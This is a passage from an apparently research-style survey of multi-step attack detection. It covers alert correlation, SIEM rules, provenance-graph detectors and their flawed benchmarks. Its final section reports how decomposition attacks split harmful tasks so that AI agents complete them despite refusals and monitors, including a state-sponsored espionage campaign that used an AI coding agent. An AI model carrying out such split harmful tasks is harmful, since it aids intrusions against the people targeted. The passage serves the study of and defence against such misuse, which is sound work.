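If a detector misses a step, the alerts on either side of it may no longer match. In *Correlating Intrusion Events and Building Attack Scenarios Through Attack Graph Distances* (2004), Noel, Robertson and Jajodia used an attack graph to estimate how many steps were missing. An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could move through a particular network by exploiting one weakness after another. They could build it from the results of a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks computers for known weaknesses.

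Before monitoring begins, their software calculates the distance between every pair of attacks on the graph, which is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. A distance of 1 means that one attack leads directly to the other, while a distance of 3 means that at least two steps in between raised no alert.

When an alert arrives, the software looks up its distance, d, from the previous alert on the same path and takes 1/d. Because a single large gap may be a detector's mistake, it smooths the result:

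new score = α × old score + (1 − α)/d

A larger α gives more weight to earlier alerts. The next table shows the calculation for eight alerts from one of their experiments, with α at 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6. The first alert has a score of 1 by definition.

| Alert | Distance from the previous alert | 1/d | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
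| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

Only alert 5 falls below the threshold, so the software reports alerts 1 to 4 as one attack and alerts 6 to 8 as another. With little smoothing, alerts 3 and 7 would also have fallen below the threshold, and the software would have split both attacks. With too much smoothing, it would have reported all eight alerts as one attack. Noel and colleagues thought alert 5 was probably the start of the second attack, but their rule leaves it out of both.

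In a larger test, they injected 10,000 intrusion events into random traffic on a model of nine computers with 105 possible attacks. They report that the software correctly separated multi-step attacks from isolated events and took about 24 milliseconds per event. They give no error rates, and they had a complete graph for the test network. In a real company, the graph goes out of date whenever someone installs software or changes a firewall.

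The graph also contains only attacks on known weaknesses, so an alert that matches none of them stays isolated. The graph does not include the actions of an employee who copies files he is allowed to read, because he exploits no weakness.

### When no step raises an alert

All three methods need at least two alerts from the same attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has a 30% chance of raising an alert, independently of the others. The chance of two or more alerts is then 47%. If each step has only a 5% chance, this falls to about 2%. If all five steps are permitted actions that no detector flags, the chance is zero, however good the correlation program is.

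An analyst can use an attack graph to infer a missing step between two alerts, then search the raw logs for traces of that step. When there are no alerts to start from, a program has to correlate the raw events.

### Correlation rules in monitoring products

Companies usually do this with a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and runs rules over them. Each product has its own rule language. Sigma is an open format that other software translates into these languages, and in 2024 its developers added a specification for correlation rules. Its main types cover counts, variety, combinations and order:

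| Sigma type | What the rule looks for | Example, for one user within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| event_count | a number of matching events | 500 file reads |
| value_count | a number of distinct values in a field | uploads to 20 different websites |
| temporal | several kinds of event in any order | a new device and a password change |
| temporal_ordered | several kinds of event in a given order | a file read, an archive and an upload |

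A correlation rule lists ordinary rules and says how to group their matches. The following one looks for a user who reads a customer file, creates an archive (a single compressed file that can hold many others) and then uploads something:

```yaml
title: Customer data read, archived and uploaded
correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
  rules:
    - customer_file_read
    - archive_created
    - external_upload
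  group-by:
    - user
  timespan: 1h
```

Separate rules define the three kinds of event. By default, these rules raise no alerts of their own, so the correlation rule can use actions that are far too common to report individually. This is the main advantage of event correlation over the methods of Valdes and Skinner, Cui, and Noel and colleagues.

The software company Elastic has a language designed for sequences, the Event Query Language. In it, the same rule could look like this, although the field names and values depend on the software that records the events:

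```
sequence by user.name with maxspan=1h
  [ file where event.action == "open" and file.path like "/customers/*" ]
  [ file where event.action == "creation" and file.extension == "zip" ]
  [ network where event.action == "upload" ]
```

The first line sets the entity and the maximum time between the first step and the last. A rule writer can also add an "until" condition, such as a logout, that cancels an unfinished sequence.

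Many products also add up risk scores for each user or computer, as NADIR did at Los Alamos, but they raise an alert when the total passes a threshold. Splunk, a widely used SIEM, supplies a rule with a threshold of 100 points in 24 hours. Suppose reading a customer file is worth 20 points, creating an archive 20, uploading data 30, logging in at night 15 and using a new device 20. Someone who does all five within 24 hours, in any order, scores 105 points and triggers an alert.

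Risk scores can therefore catch combinations that nobody has written down as a sequence. But someone still has to decide which actions get points, and how many. Adding points is equivalent to the sequential tests used for port scans if the points are proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the actions are independent. In practice, analysts often choose the points by judgment, and the actions are often related. An employee who travels abroad with a new laptop may get points for the device, the country and the hour, all because of one harmless trip.

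### Running the rule over a log

The next table shows the one-hour rule applied to a short log. The third column shows the number of partial matches in memory if the software keeps all of them, as the state-machine detector USTAT did. The last column shows the number if it keeps only the newest partial match at each stage for each user, as Elastic's software does.

| Time | Event | Keeping all | Keeping the newest |
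|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ana reads customer file A | 1 | 1 |
| 9:05 | Ben reads customer file B | 2 | 2 |
| 9:10 | Ana reads customer file C | 3 | 2 |
| 9:15 | Ana creates an archive | 5 | 2 |
| 9:20 | Carla uploads a brochure | 5 | 2 |
| 9:50 | Ana uploads a file | 5 (two alerts) | 1 (one alert) |
| 10:20 | Ben creates an archive | 0 | 0 |
| 10:25 | Ben uploads a file | 0 | 0 |

At 9:15, software that keeps everything stores "A, then archive" and "C, then archive". It also keeps the two original reads in case Ana makes another archive. Ana's upload then completes both sequences. Carla's upload matches nothing because she has not done the earlier steps. Ben does all three steps, but he takes 80 minutes and his read expires after 60, so the rule misses him.

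A longer time span would catch Ben, but it takes more memory. Suppose 10,000 employees each read 40 customer files a day. With a span of 20 working days, software that keeps everything stores 8 million reads. If each employee then creates ten archives, every archive combines with each of that employee's 800 earlier reads, adding another 80 million partial matches. Keeping only the newest limits the total to two partial matches per employee, or 20,000, whatever the span. It loses no alerts under this rule, because the newest read always has the most time left. However, the alert about Ana lists only file C, so an analyst has to search the logs to find that she also read file A.

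False alerts are harder to limit than memory use. Over a month, almost anyone who works with customers will read a customer file, create an archive and upload something. The rule does not check whether the archive contained the file or whether Ana uploaded that archive. Checking this requires knowing how one action led to another, which provenance graphs record.

The order of events in the log can also be wrong. Navarro and colleagues list this among the main difficulties in detecting multi-step attacks. If the clock on the computer that records uploads is ten minutes slow, an upload that came five minutes after the archive appears to come before it, and the ordered rule misses the sequence. An unordered rule would find it but raise more false alerts.

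### Adding up evidence over months

A program can cover a much longer period if, like CUSUM, it keeps one number for each person and discards the events. In *Accumulating Evidence of Insider Attacks* (2009), Chivers, Nobles and colleagues proposed that this number be the estimated probability that a person or computer is an attacker. The program updates the estimate with Bayes' theorem, and a high estimate leads to closer investigation.

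The base rate determines how much evidence such a program needs. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a thief, and some kind of event is 1.2 times as likely from a thief as from anyone else. Twenty of these events multiply the odds by 1.2^20, or about 38, which raises the probability to only 0.4%. Reaching 50% takes 51 events. At one event a week, that is almost a year, and a full calculation would also have to lower the estimate for every week without one. Accumulating evidence slowly works much better when the evidence is stronger or comes in several independent kinds.

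*Beehive* (Yen and colleagues, 2013) correlated raw logs from EMC, a large maker of data storage systems whose network produced about 1.4 billion log messages a day. Beehive reduced each computer's daily activity to 15 measures, such as the number of websites the computer had contacted for the first time, and looked for computers that differed from the rest. In two weeks it reported 784 incidents, only eight of which EMC's existing security tools had detected.

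About a quarter of these incidents involved malicious software or needed further investigation, and 39% were violations of company policy. The rest involved automated programs that the analysts could not identify. The raw logs contained much that the alerts had missed. However, Beehive compared computers one day at a time, so it could detect an unusual day but not a small excess that continued for months.

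### Tests in working security operations centers

A security operations center is the team that investigates a company's alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in such centers and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts said that many of the alerts they dismiss are technically correct, because the suspicious action did happen, but for a legitimate reason. For example, an administrator may have run a password-testing tool on purpose. Better matching of alerts does not solve this, since several alerts about the same authorized test will also match.

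One solution is to learn from analysts' earlier decisions. Van Ede and colleagues did this in *DeepCASE* (2022), using about ten million alerts from 20 organizations. Their program examines each alert together with up to ten earlier ones from the same computer, none more than a day old. It groups alerts that occur in similar contexts, so an analyst can make one decision for a whole group. This reduced manual work by about 90%, and the program underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. In ten million alerts, that could still mean up to 100 mistakes, and genuine attacks may be just as rare.

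*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a much larger system that joins alerts into incidents for customers of Microsoft's Defender security software, using shared evidence such as accounts, files and addresses. It reports 99% accuracy, based on customer feedback and expert investigations. Customers can easily notice when the software has joined two unrelated alerts, but they are much less likely to notice when it has failed to link two related incidents.

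*AACT* (Turcotte et al., 2025) predicts how analysts would judge an alert and closes those it expects them to dismiss. In a six-month test at a working security operations center, it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

These studies measured how well the programs handled existing alerts. Their error rates exclude attacks that never raised an alert, and a company has no list of those attacks to check against. It can roughly estimate how many it misses by staging slow attacks made of permitted actions and recording which ones its analysts find.

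## Linking events by cause in provenance graphs, from 2015

The one-hour rule for customer files could not show whether Ana had uploaded customer data or only a brochure. It also missed Ben because he took longer than an hour.

A busy computer runs many programs every hour, so grouping events by time window joins unrelated events, and a window long enough to catch an attacker who waits three weeks joins far more of them. Grouping by network address joins the activity of everyone in an office that shares one address, and it separates the steps of an attacker who moves between computers. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, say that SIEM systems, which often correlate events by features such as timestamps, lack the precision to connect steps on different computers over weeks or months.

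A provenance graph connects events by possible cause. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges show which could have influenced which. In 2003, King and Chen built a tool that used audit logs to reconstruct an intrusion from a single suspicious item. Research grew after 2015, when DARPA began a four-year program called Transparent Computing. In its exercises, professional testers attacked monitored computers, and researchers used the recordings to test most later detectors.

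### Tracing a stolen file to a download

The next table shows six lines from a computer's log. The last column gives the direction in which data or control flowed.

| Line | Time | Event | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 9:00 | Browser saves viewer.exe | browser → viewer.exe |
| 2 | Day 1, 9:02 | viewer.exe starts running | viewer.exe → viewer |
| 3 | Day 4, 14:00 | Viewer reads customers.db | customers.db → viewer |
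| 4 | Day 4, 14:02 | Viewer writes copy.zip | viewer → copy.zip |
| 5 | Day 9, 3:00 | Sync program reads copy.zip | copy.zip → sync program |
| 6 | Day 9, 3:01 | Sync program sends data to an unknown address | sync program → address |

Joining the flows gives this graph:

```
browser --1--> viewer.exe --2--> viewer --4--> copy.zip --5--> sync --6--> address
                                   ^
                                   |
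                                   3
                                   |
                              customers.db
```

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, give the rule for connecting two events. If the first is a flow from u₁ to v₁ at time t₁ and the second a flow from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂, the second depends on the first when

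v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

Suppose an analyst notices the transfer in line 6. Backward tracking applies the rule repeatedly:

1. Before it sent the data, the sync program had read copy.zip.
2. Before that, the viewer had written copy.zip.
3. Before it wrote copy.zip, the viewer had read customers.db and had started from viewer.exe.
4. The browser had saved viewer.exe.

The analyst now knows which file may have leaked and how the attacker probably got in. The gap of nearly five days between lines 4 and 5 doesn't affect the search, because the rule has no time window. If the mail program had sent a message at 14:01 on day 4, a time window would have included it, even though no path connects it to the theft. If the viewer had read a price list on day 5, the search would exclude that too, because copy.zip already existed. Forward tracking searches in the other direction, from viewer.exe to everything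 the download could have affected.

The path also crosses from one program to another, so a separate "no send after read" machine for each program would miss it. But the path shows only that data could have flowed this way. The viewer may have filled copy.zip with something other than customer records.

### HOLMES: connecting the stages of an intrusion

Backward tracking needs a suspicious event to start from. Milajerdi and colleagues' detector, HOLMES, looks for the usual stages of an intrusion and checks that they are connected. In one of its test attacks, the intruder took over a web server by sending it malicious data. The server then connected to the intruder's computer, gained administrator rights, read usernames and password hashes, saved them in a temporary file, sent the file out and deleted it. Several of these events look ordinary because web servers receive data and open connections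 all day.

HOLMES processes a log in five steps:

1. It builds a provenance graph in memory. When an event changes what a file or process depends on, HOLMES creates a new version of that node, so that later influences do not appear to affect earlier events.
2. It searches the graph for patterns based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each pattern belongs to a stage and has a severity. For example, reading data from an untrusted address is a possible first compromise, with low severity.
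3. It checks prerequisites. Starting a command-line program counts as "establishing a foothold" only if a sufficiently strong path leads to it from a process that matched a first compromise.
4. It joins the matches into a smaller graph of attack steps, and removes weak connections and those it has learned to expect in harmless activity.
5. It scores each of these graphs by the severity of its steps and paths, and shows analysts the highest-ranked ones.

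The prerequisites in HOLMES resemble those in Cui's method of alert correlation, but HOLMES requires a path between events in the log, whereas Cui's program could link a failed probe to an unrelated attack on the same computer. HOLMES can also use events that are much too common to report individually, such as reading from an untrusted address.

Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attack scenarios from DARPA's program and ran it live for two weeks in one of the exercises. They report that it clearly separated attacks from harmless activity. It extracted 86 suspicious steps from five days of logs with about 3 million events. In another case, it summarized an attack recorded in 10 million audit records as a graph with 16 nodes.

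These results depend on patterns that experts wrote in advance. HOLMES also assumes that the system is clean when monitoring begins and that the attack comes from outside, so it isn't designed to catch an employee who emails customer records he has permission to read.

### NoDoze: how rare is the whole chain?

Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, used the rarity of events to sort alerts from other detectors. Their program does this in three steps:

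1. It builds a graph of the events that led to the alert and followed from it.
2. It gives each event a score based on how normal that event is in the organization's history.
3. It spreads the scores along the graph's edges and combines them into one score for the alert.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, multiplies the frequencies of the steps. Suppose a detector raises the same alert twice because a compression program packed many files.

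| Step | Nightly backup | Possible theft |
|---|---|---|
| What started the chain | scheduler starts backup program: 1 in 2 | document editor starts command shell: 1 in 1,000 |
| What started the compression | backup program: 9 in 10 | command shell: 1 in 50 |
| Where the archive went | backup server: 4 in 5 | new outside address: 1 in 200 |
| Product | 0.36 | 1 in 10 million |

The compression event looks the same in both cases, but the chains around it differ greatly. Simply multiplying the frequencies would also make every long chain look rare, since even ten steps with a frequency of 0.8 each give about 0.11. A usable score therefore has to adjust for chain length.

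Like Denning's 1987 Markov model, this kind of score misses an unusual combination of common steps. Because the program starts from an alert, it also cannot find an attack that triggers no alert.

*NoDoze* reports that its program reduced the number of false alarms by 86% in a test on 364 alerts. This saved more than 90 hours of analysts' time, assuming each false alarm takes at least 17 minutes to investigate. The graphs for real attacks were about a hundred times smaller than those from earlier tools. The data came from an organization with 200 computers, according to Mercer (2019) in *Hassan's NoDoze Brings Triage to Security*.

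Speed may be a problem in larger organizations. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) says that provenance-based methods can take over a minute per alert. Mercer quotes an average of 17,000 alerts a week for a large company. At a minute each, a week's alerts would take 283 hours to process, so one computer handling them one at a time could not keep up.

### Orthrus: learning which events to expect

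Learned detectors need neither attack patterns nor an initial alert. Orthrus, published in 2025, learns from harmless activity what kinds of event to expect between two nodes. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, tested a version that works as follows:

1. It converts file names, paths and command lines into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts.
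2. It combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbors and with a memory of its earlier events.
3. For each event, it uses the two nodes to predict the type, such as a read, a write or the start of a program.
4. It calculates a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual type a low probability. With the usual formula, −ln p, an event with a predicted probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6.
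5. It gives each node the highest loss of any of its events, and raises an alert if this exceeds the highest score in a separate period of harmless activity.

Orthrus considers events together in the second step, but it then scores a node by its highest loss, which comes from its single most surprising event. Small deviations therefore do not add up, and a process with a thousand mildly surprising events scores no higher than a process with one such event. NIDES, SRI's detector from the 1990s, could react to many small deviations at once.

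The threshold in the fifth step also depends on how much harmless data the operator has. If the earlier period contains N harmless nodes and normal activity doesn't change, a new harmless node scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(N + 1). A million new harmless nodes would then produce about ten false alerts if N is 99,999, and about 1,000 if N is 999. When Moon and colleagues reduced the amount of harmless data for one trained model, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to as many as 464.

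Other learned detectors reported excellent results on DARPA's recordings. On the Cadets recording, the released versions of Flash, MAGIC and ThreaTrace reach a precision (the share of detections that are correct) of 93% to 94% and find at least 99.8% of the nodes labelled as part of an attack. Both figures use the developers' own scoring methods, which turned out to affect the results greatly.

### When everything depends on everything

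Long-running programs cause a problem called dependency explosion. Suppose the sync program in the six-line example had been running for a month and had read 5,000 files before it sent the data. The log would record what the program read and sent, but not which file went into which transfer, so backward tracking would return all 5,000 files and every program that wrote to them.

The number of false connections grows quickly. If a program reads a file and sends it, and does this for 1,000 files in turn, there are 1,000 real connections between reads and sends. But in the graph, the first send appears to depend on one read, the second on two, and the last on all 1,000. The graph therefore contains 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 connections, of which 99.8% are false. A path from a secret file to an outside address is then very weak evidence that the file was sent there.

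HOLMES reduces the problem by estimating how strong each connection is. It checks which processes along the path started which others, since an attacker who controls one process also controls those it starts. A path through unrelated programs is weaker evidence.

A more thorough solution is to record what happens inside programs. Some tools divide a long-running process into smaller units, such as one for each request it handles. Taint tracking follows data through a program, and researchers have since adapted it to AI agents. Li and colleagues report that such fine-grained recording slows programs by a factor of 2 to 10 and sometimes requires help from the software's vendor.

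Storage grows too, even without fine-grained recording. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 petabytes of logs a year for a bank with 20,000 computers, or almost 10 GB per computer per day. HOLMES's graph uses less than 5 bytes per event on average, but one computer can produce tens of millions of events a day. At 20 million events each, the bank's computers would add as much as 2 TB a day to a graph held in memory.

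### Five detectors in a company's network

Until recently, researchers mostly evaluated these detectors on DARPA's recordings. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, used data from two security services at a large technology company, one with about 5,000 users on Windows and the other with about 10,000 on Linux. They ran Orthrus, MAGIC, Flash, Kairos and NodLink using the settings from each detector's developers.

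The evaluation used two real attacks. In the first, intruders broke into more than 2,000 cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the second, an information thief was already on the computer when monitoring began, so the training data included some of the thief's activity. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious item above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. NodLink scores processes, while the others score all nodes.

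| Detector | AUC, mining | Malicious / harmless items flagged | AUC, information theft | Malicious / harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 39% | 39% / 51% | 42% | 19% / 35% |
| Flash | 54% | 0.4% / 4% | 49% | 25% / 30% |
| Orthrus | 64% | 0.03% / 0.004% | 54% | 0% / 0.08% |
| Kairos | 56% | 2% / 52% | 48% | 13% / 26% |
| NodLink | 92% | 86% / 19% | 94% | 95% / 13% |

Only NodLink did well, apparently because it relies heavily on the text of commands. The miners used encoded commands, which looked unusual. But NodLink also flagged almost 40,000 harmless processes on one computer in one day. Many were repeated runs of the same programs. With each program counted once, NodLink flagged 112 malicious programs and 321 harmless ones, which is still a lot to investigate on one computer.

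Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one computer works on another. On a Windows computer, the average AUC fell from 87% to 60% when the training data came from a different Windows user, and to 49% when it came from Linux. That last drop, of 38 percentage points, applies only to moving from Linux to Windows, though their summary presents it as the general effect of changing platforms. When tested on Linux, detectors trained on Windows averaged 64%, compared with 51% for those trained on Linux.

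On a computer whose activity changed every day, three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items over a week without attacks. Xiao and colleagues reduced NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar processes and dismissing any group of more than 20. This rule might also dismiss attacks, since the mining attack ran the same malicious programs hundreds of times.

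The study covers one company, which cannot publish the data. Xiao and colleagues also chose the attacks from alerts raised by a rule-based detector, so the test could not include attacks that triggered no rule.

### A list of known programs does better

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on DARPA's recordings under the same conditions. They used one set of labels, excluded known recording errors and set each learned detector's threshold without using data from the test period. They trained each model five times because results can vary with the random starting values.

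The developers of Theseus compared it, Orthrus, MAGIC and a simpler detector called Velox with an allowlist. The allowlist flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in the training data. It does not use a graph or learn anything about behavior.

One of their measures, F1, combines precision P with recall R, the share of attack processes found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Recording | Descriptive fields filled in | F1 of the allowlist | Best F1 of a learned detector |
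|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist scored highest on all four recordings, although its scores were poor too. On FiveDirections, only about 3 in 1,000 of the processes it flagged were part of the attack. On Theia, where the recording described most nodes in detail, Theseus had far fewer false positives and clearly outperformed the other learned detectors. With a lower threshold, Theseus also outperformed the allowlist, reaching an F1 of 0.623, but Guerra and colleagues found that threshold by examining the test results.

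High scores on other measures can hide these failures. On Cadets, 88% of Velox's alerts were correct on average, but it found well under 1% of the attack processes. That might be enough to alert an analyst but would not help much in reconstructing the attack. On Trace, MAGIC had an AUC of 99.7%, but none of its alerts were correct. As in Axelsson's small-office example, attacks are so rare that even a tiny share of harmless items can outnumber them.

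The allowlist's success also shows that many of the attacks in these recordings brought in unfamiliar programs. An attacker who uses only programs already on the computer would evade the allowlist. Good results on these recordings therefore do not show that a detector can catch an attack made of ordinary actions. Guerra and colleagues caution that their results do not show that provenance-based detection is ineffective in general.

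### How 7 correct alerts became 94% precision

Moon and colleagues examined the published code of nine detectors and ran four of them. On Cadets, ThreaTrace raised 994 alerts, but only seven were for nodes that its developers had labelled as part of the attack. Its precision was therefore 0.7%, compared with 93.8% under the developers' scoring.

The difference comes from two rules about neighboring nodes. If the detector flags a node, the scoring program also counts labelled nodes within two steps of it as found. ThreaTrace had flagged seven labelled nodes, and this rule added 12,840 that it had not flagged. The program also ignores false alerts within two steps of a labelled node, which removed 144 of the 987. The result is 12,847 / (12,847 + 843), or 93.8%.

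A false alert near an attack could still help an analyst find the attack, but in a densely connected graph, most nodes may be near one. Moon and colleagues checked this with Velox's false alerts. On Cadets, an average of 79% were within two steps of a labelled node, compared with 82% of similar harmless nodes that no copy of the detector had flagged. On Theia, the figures were 85% and 71%, so the false alerts there were somewhat closer to the attack than chance would explain.

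Precision also depends on the labels. With a much shorter list from Orthrus's developers, ThreaTrace's precision is only 4% under the neighbor rules, while its exact precision rises slightly to 0.9%. Moon and colleagues conclude that shared labels, which Guerra and colleagues used, make precision comparable only if the scoring rules also match.

Four of the nine implementations, including those of Orthrus and Velox, used the attack labels in the test data to choose which model version or threshold to report. Moon and colleagues measured the effect of this by training 40 copies of each detector on each of two recordings. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure the share of attacks a detector finds at different levels of precision. An attack counts as found if the detector raises at least one correct alert for it.

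| Detector and recording | Version chosen with test labels | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, Cadets | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, Cadets | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, Theia | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, Theia | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The scores fell by 44% to 52%, but the detector that scored higher on each recording did not change. So a published ranking can be right even when the published scores are much too high.

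Moon and colleagues also found an error that affects an influential 2025 result. Bilot and colleagues had shown that Velox, which was supposed to use only fixed descriptions of nodes, such as their names, could match more complex detectors. They concluded that detection "does not require modeling graph patterns". But the code accidentally multiplied some descriptions by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of times the node had received data in the current batch of events, so Velox did get some information about the graph.

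When Velox used only each node's type (process, file or connection), correcting the error reduced its score from 0.220 to 0.001 on Cadets and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on Theia. When it also used names, the correction lowered the score on Cadets but made no clear difference on Theia. A simple detector can compete with a complex one, but the original experiment does not prove that names alone are enough.

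### Which earlier claims hold up?

The claim that learned detectors identify attacks almost perfectly does not hold up. The evidence for using provenance graphs to investigate an attack once something looks suspicious is less affected, because tracing a stolen file back to a download does not depend on these scores, though it does require complete records. Guerra and colleagues found that 59% of the events in Trace and 58% in Theia involved something other than a process, file or network connection that the graph could identify. Typical provenance graphs omit these events, and a single missing edge can break the path between the file and the download.

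None of the three studies reran HOLMES or NoDoze, so the evidence for both systems still comes from their developers' tests. Moon and colleagues did run CAPTAIN, a later detector that also uses expert rules. With tuned settings, 39 of its 264 alerts (15%) were for labelled nodes, compared with less than 1% of alerts from the released versions of Flash, MAGIC and ThreaTrace. This is only one test, but it gives some support to HOLMES's approach of looking for known kinds of attack step.

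Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018) claimed more broadly in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* that, with sufficiently complete recording, the graph of an intrusion must differ from that of legitimate activity. They argued that even if an insider's every step is allowed, the chain from collecting documents to sending them out forms an abnormal part of the graph. They also warned that measures such as precision could be misleading because such graphs are difficult to label.

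The newer studies do not refute the claim about the graph, but they show that a difference from past activity is not enough to identify an attack. On the real computer that Xiao and colleagues examined, about 20% of processes had only events that were absent from the training data, so harmless activity often differs from the past too. An attack can also differ very little from harmless activity. If one employee emails customer records to an auditor and another emails them to a competitor, the two graphs may be identical except for the recipient's address.

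## Harmful tasks split across prompts, sessions and accounts, from 2023

Companies that sell access to large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a monitor that checks each request or conversation. A decomposition attack gets past both by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants also do.

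Glukhov and colleagues warned in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that someone can reconstruct a forbidden answer from permitted ones. This is the inference problem of the 1970s, except that the secret is information held in a model instead of a colleague's salary. This version is also harder to audit, because nobody can write a model's answers as equations and calculate what they jointly imply.

In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker can combine two models to complete a harmful task. The strong model has the necessary knowledge but refuses harmful tasks, while the weak model complies but can't do the hard parts. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the harmless-looking pieces, and the weak model assembles the result.

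Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker. They define misuse uplift as

uplift = share of tasks completed with the attack − share the weak model completes alone

The test set consists of 50 multiple-choice biology questions, selected from 4,800 generated ones because safety-trained models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. An attacker using an improved version of the attack got 50.6% right. The difference overstates the uplift, because the weak model can get 25% by guessing among the four options.

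Newer models are still vulnerable. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and file storage. They gave each agent 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying an audit log. Six of the agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the researchers split each task into about six pieces and cleared the conversation after every piece, the same agents refused a piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks. They completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones, and failed the rest mostly because of mistakes in using the tools.

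Guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, did not help much either. Three of them labelled about 97% of the pieces benign. If a guard model has an independent 3% chance of flagging each piece, it flags at least one piece in only about 17% of six-piece tasks.

### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a real attack of this kind. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that its programming agent, Claude Code, did 80% to 90% of the work.

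The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as checking a login or extracting data, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Only the software kept track of the whole attack and collected the results from different sessions. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses.

According to Anthropic, it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The group was fairly conspicuous, since at its peak it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A more patient attacker would be harder to notice. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, but the group had already broken into some of its targets.

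*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. In its own account, Anthropic does not explain how it did this and says only that it is developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

### Reading the whole conversation

Requests are easiest to link when they occur in a single conversation. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor for this case. As each new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the earlier ones and judges whether they serve a harmful goal, so the conversation serves as the monitor's state. Chen and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes a split task harder to recognize.

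*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned Chen's tasks into full conversations with an agent and compared several monitors on them. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that saw the whole conversation so far flagged 96%. The history clearly helps, but a 10% false-positive rate would interrupt 100,000 of every million harmless conversations.

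A flag's usefulness also depends on when it is raised. In one of their examples, an agent drafts a phishing email to collect people's passwords and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would come too early, before any sign of harm, and one at message 71 would come too late to stop the theft.

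Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. Chen's benchmark gives credit for any flag at or before the piece that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flags every first message would get a perfect detection score.

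The next table shows results for monitors based on one language model, Gemma 4. Each figure uses the threshold that gives the best result within the 10% limit.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without history | 78% | 33% |
| All messages so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94% | 43% |
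| Passages that another step extracts from the history | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. The second monitor's low score is partly a technicality, because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the monitors' scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Many of the early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a reviewer might see no reason to end such a conversation. An operator who cares only about prevention may not mind, since an early flag does stop the attack. For most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, though no harm had been done.

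The exact window scores are uncertain because one language model wrote all the conversations and other models marked where the harm began. In a check on 40 conversations, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

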